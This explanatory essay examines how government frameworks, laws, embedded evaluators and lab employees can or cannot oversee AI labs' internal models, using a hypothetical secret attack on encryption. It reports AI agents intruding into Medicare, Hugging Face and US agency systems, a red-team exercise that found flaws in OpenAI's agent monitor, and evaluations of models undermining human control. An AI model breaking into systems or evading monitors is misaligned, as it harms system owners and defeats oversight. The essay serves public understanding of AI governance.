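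The government's request that labs pause their code-breaking work did cover internal models, and the government could make it because the labs had reported their progress. Labs do not always report problems so quickly. Görgen (2026) recounts in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* that OpenAI learned in August that one of its agents had broken into Australia's Medicare portal, but told the Australian government on 10 September, through a public mailbox.

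### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. It encourages companies to put controls in place during training, before models are released. Companies are also supposed to set up a team to prevent unintended intrusions and to hire an outside auditor, who reports to an independent committee. According to Görgen, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, said that this committee is each company's board.

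The accord therefore reaches further inside the companies than the June framework but gives the government less control. No public authority receives the auditors' reports or can punish a company that breaks its promises. Basu (2026) summed up part of the accord as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering making the accord legally binding.

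The accord originally had no deadlines. In December, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX agreed to form their safety teams and hire auditors by 31 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). They must have minimum internal standards by 31 January, and aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance by then. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

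Even a thorough safety auditor might overlook a secret mathematical result, because the accord is mainly about keeping models under control. If an employee asked a model to attack a cipher and it did as asked, the controls would have worked as intended.

### What European and Californian law requires

The European Union's AI Act applies to general-purpose models that companies place on the European market. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a model is placed on the market. Recital 97, which helps courts interpret the law, adds that the duties should not apply when a company uses its own model only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. But it says that models with "systemic risk", which include the most capable ones, should always be subject to the relevant duties.

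How this applies to an internal model may depend on how the lab built it. Under its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission treats further training by a model's developer as part of that model's life cycle. If OpenAI made its autumn model by training Astra further, the duties attached to Astra could also cover the autumn model. The Commission would find it much harder to regulate a model that OpenAI trained from scratch and never sold in Europe.

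California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including risks from internal use of their models. They must also send non-public summaries of their internal-use risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

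But the law defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident must be capable of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage, and it must involve one of a few listed dangers. A cyberattack counts if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight, so a secret code-breaking method used under employees' direction might not qualify, even if it could expose millions of bank accounts. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, less than a sixth of what the Navier–Stokes computation would have cost at public prices.

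### METR's work inside Anthropic

In October, Anthropic gave employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The company explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious users or reveal commercial secrets. Anthropic wanted outside evaluators to understand its systems as well as its own staff do.

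According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), METR has six people at Anthropic, and the company cannot veto their reports. But Anthropic can require METR to remove some sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

In November, METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still give its main conclusions about risk and describe which evidence it had left out. It found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. It attributed most of the speedup to AI, though with substantial uncertainty. At the faster rate, a three-month lead represents about as much progress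 as a six-month lead did before, which makes Cotra's scenario somewhat more plausible.

A committee of the British Parliament asked Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the redacted information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other AI developers. Anthropic would not give the committee the full report, although White accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

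Anthropic's reason for the redactions is serious, because publishing its training methods could intensify the race that worries many of its critics. But the committee could not judge whether each redaction was necessary. Anthropic could let a public body read the full report in confidence. Britain's AI Security Institute, which already works with the company on model safety, would be an obvious choice.

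METR has shown some willingness to disagree publicly with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models in mid-July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic. Some METR staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and METR shares a research centre with some lab staff. Anthropic's chief executive compared evaluators like METR to supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges objects that bank supervisors have legal authority, while Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. METR does not accept payment for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss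 of control*. This reduces one conflict of interest but does not give METR the power to make Anthropic stop anything.

### Four assessors inside OpenAI

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised evaluators "employee level" access. In November the company announced agreements with METR and three other organisations. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the programme was much more restrictive than Altman had promised. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz agreed but praised the choice of evaluators and noted that OpenAI had let them in voluntarily.

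Under the terms in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe each organization's agreement in more detail.

| Assessor at OpenAI | What it examines | Particular limits or audience |
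|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine human control, including during internal use | It can publish what employees say only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The work stays within the run and access that OpenAI has agreed to |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | It cannot publish results about internal-only models |
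| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

The restriction on what Transluce can make public matters most here. Its staff will have six weeks with a handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, and can read the models' raw reasoning. If they learn something alarming about an internal-only model, they can tell the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board but not the public. They can disclose when redactions have significantly affected their conclusions and which requests for access OpenAI turned down.

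These terms are still an improvement on testing a model just before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught incidents like the one in July, when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because the trouble began much earlier in development. Outsiders have also found things that OpenAI missed. According to Görgen, Transluce discovered that OpenAI's agents had got into websites of the US Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission. But an unpublished theorem may be harder for outsiders to find than an intrusion, because it can stay entirely within the lab instead of leaving traces on someone else's computer.

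### What employees can reveal

Employees are likely to know about an internal result before any auditor does, and they may also see danger early. Görgen cites a New York Times report that OpenAI staff had warned managers months before the Hugging Face incident that the company was not monitoring new models well enough during tests. The managers answered that testing had to move quickly to meet the release schedule.

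On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety (Associated Press, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). Korbak said that talking to METR was his job, and that he was told the problem was how he had communicated with it. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

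Outsiders cannot tell who is right without seeing what the researchers shared and what they had permission to share. A company needs some confidentiality rules, especially if a leak could expose a weakness in encryption, but those rules can deter people from reporting dangers. The three researchers wrote in a letter that they feared the company's communications about their dismissal had discouraged open disagreement on safety. That could happen even if OpenAI's account is correct, because other employees may not know exactly what they are allowed to share.

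California law protects employees who report a danger if their work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or certain managers and colleagues if they have good reason to believe that a catastrophic risk poses a substantial danger to the public. These options don't include outside evaluators such as METR. A mathematician at a lab who discovered a code-breaking method might not be covered, since assessing such risks may not be part of the job.

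### The danger of giving the state control

Stronger government checks would address some of these problems, but they could also concentrate power further. When officials delay a model's release, the lab may still have the capability and the government may get access too, while everyone else has to wait. The state can also use force in ways a company cannot.

Forethought's essay ranked an alliance between a head of government and a leading AI company among the most dangerous routes to extreme power, and secret control over access would make such an alliance easier. A president could approve one company's models and hold back its rival's, or reserve the strongest models for the government's own agencies. There is no public evidence that the June withdrawal had such a purpose, but as long as the framework's terms remain secret, outsiders would struggle to notice if a later withdrawal did.

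State control looks most dangerous for code-breaking, since intelligence agencies already have messages to decrypt. The security clearances the NSA was considering for researchers could keep criminals from learning how to break an encryption scheme, but could also exclude many of the independent cryptographers who would design its replacement. The case for secrecy is much weaker for ordinary mathematics, and a government that restricted access would mostly hold back its own scientists.

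Courts and legislatures can restrain a government, but a court can judge a refusal properly only if it knows the standard officials were supposed to apply. Publishing the framework's rules and letting a legislative committee examine secret decisions would keep government control in place but make it less dangerous.

### What the checks would reveal about a secret attack on encryption

Suppose an internal model found a practical attack on a common encryption scheme in January 2027, and the lab said nothing.

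| Check | Does it reach internal models? | Who would probably learn of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Mainly if the company shares the model with foreign nationals | Nobody |
| Pre-release access | Only shortly before release | Officials, if they tested the model on encryption |
| White House accord | Yes | The auditor and the board, if the auditor looked for it |
| EU law | In some cases | Probably nobody outside the lab |
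| Californian law | Yes | State officials, if the lab classed it as a catastrophic risk |
| METR at Anthropic | Yes | METR, though Anthropic could redact the details |
| Assessors at OpenAI | Yes, within the agreed scope | Possibly the assessor and a board committee |
| Employees | Yes | Colleagues, and outsiders only if someone reported it |

Given their current work, the auditors are less likely to discover a lab's unpublished results than one would expect from their access. OpenAI's assessors are studying alignment and monitoring, and no title on METR's list of updates up to 5 November concerns mathematics or cryptography. AGMAI could ask a lab about its unpublished results but has no authority to demand an answer.

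Computing bills would not reveal the attack either. An effort the size of the Navier–Stokes run would stand out, but Claude's attack on HAWK cost only about $100,000. An auditor would have to search the prompts and the models' reports for work on encryption, which would require good records. METR's list includes a three-week exercise in which a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents.

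Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that discussion of auditing is ahead of the science, because there is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. A model's ability to break codes is easier to test. Auditors could give it weakened versions of real ciphers and measure how much work its attacks save. This would show what the model could do even if the lab had hidden the model's earlier results.

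An auditor who found a working attack could not safely publish it. An auditor free to tell the US government would probably go to the NSA, which could help protect the affected systems but might also want to use the attack.
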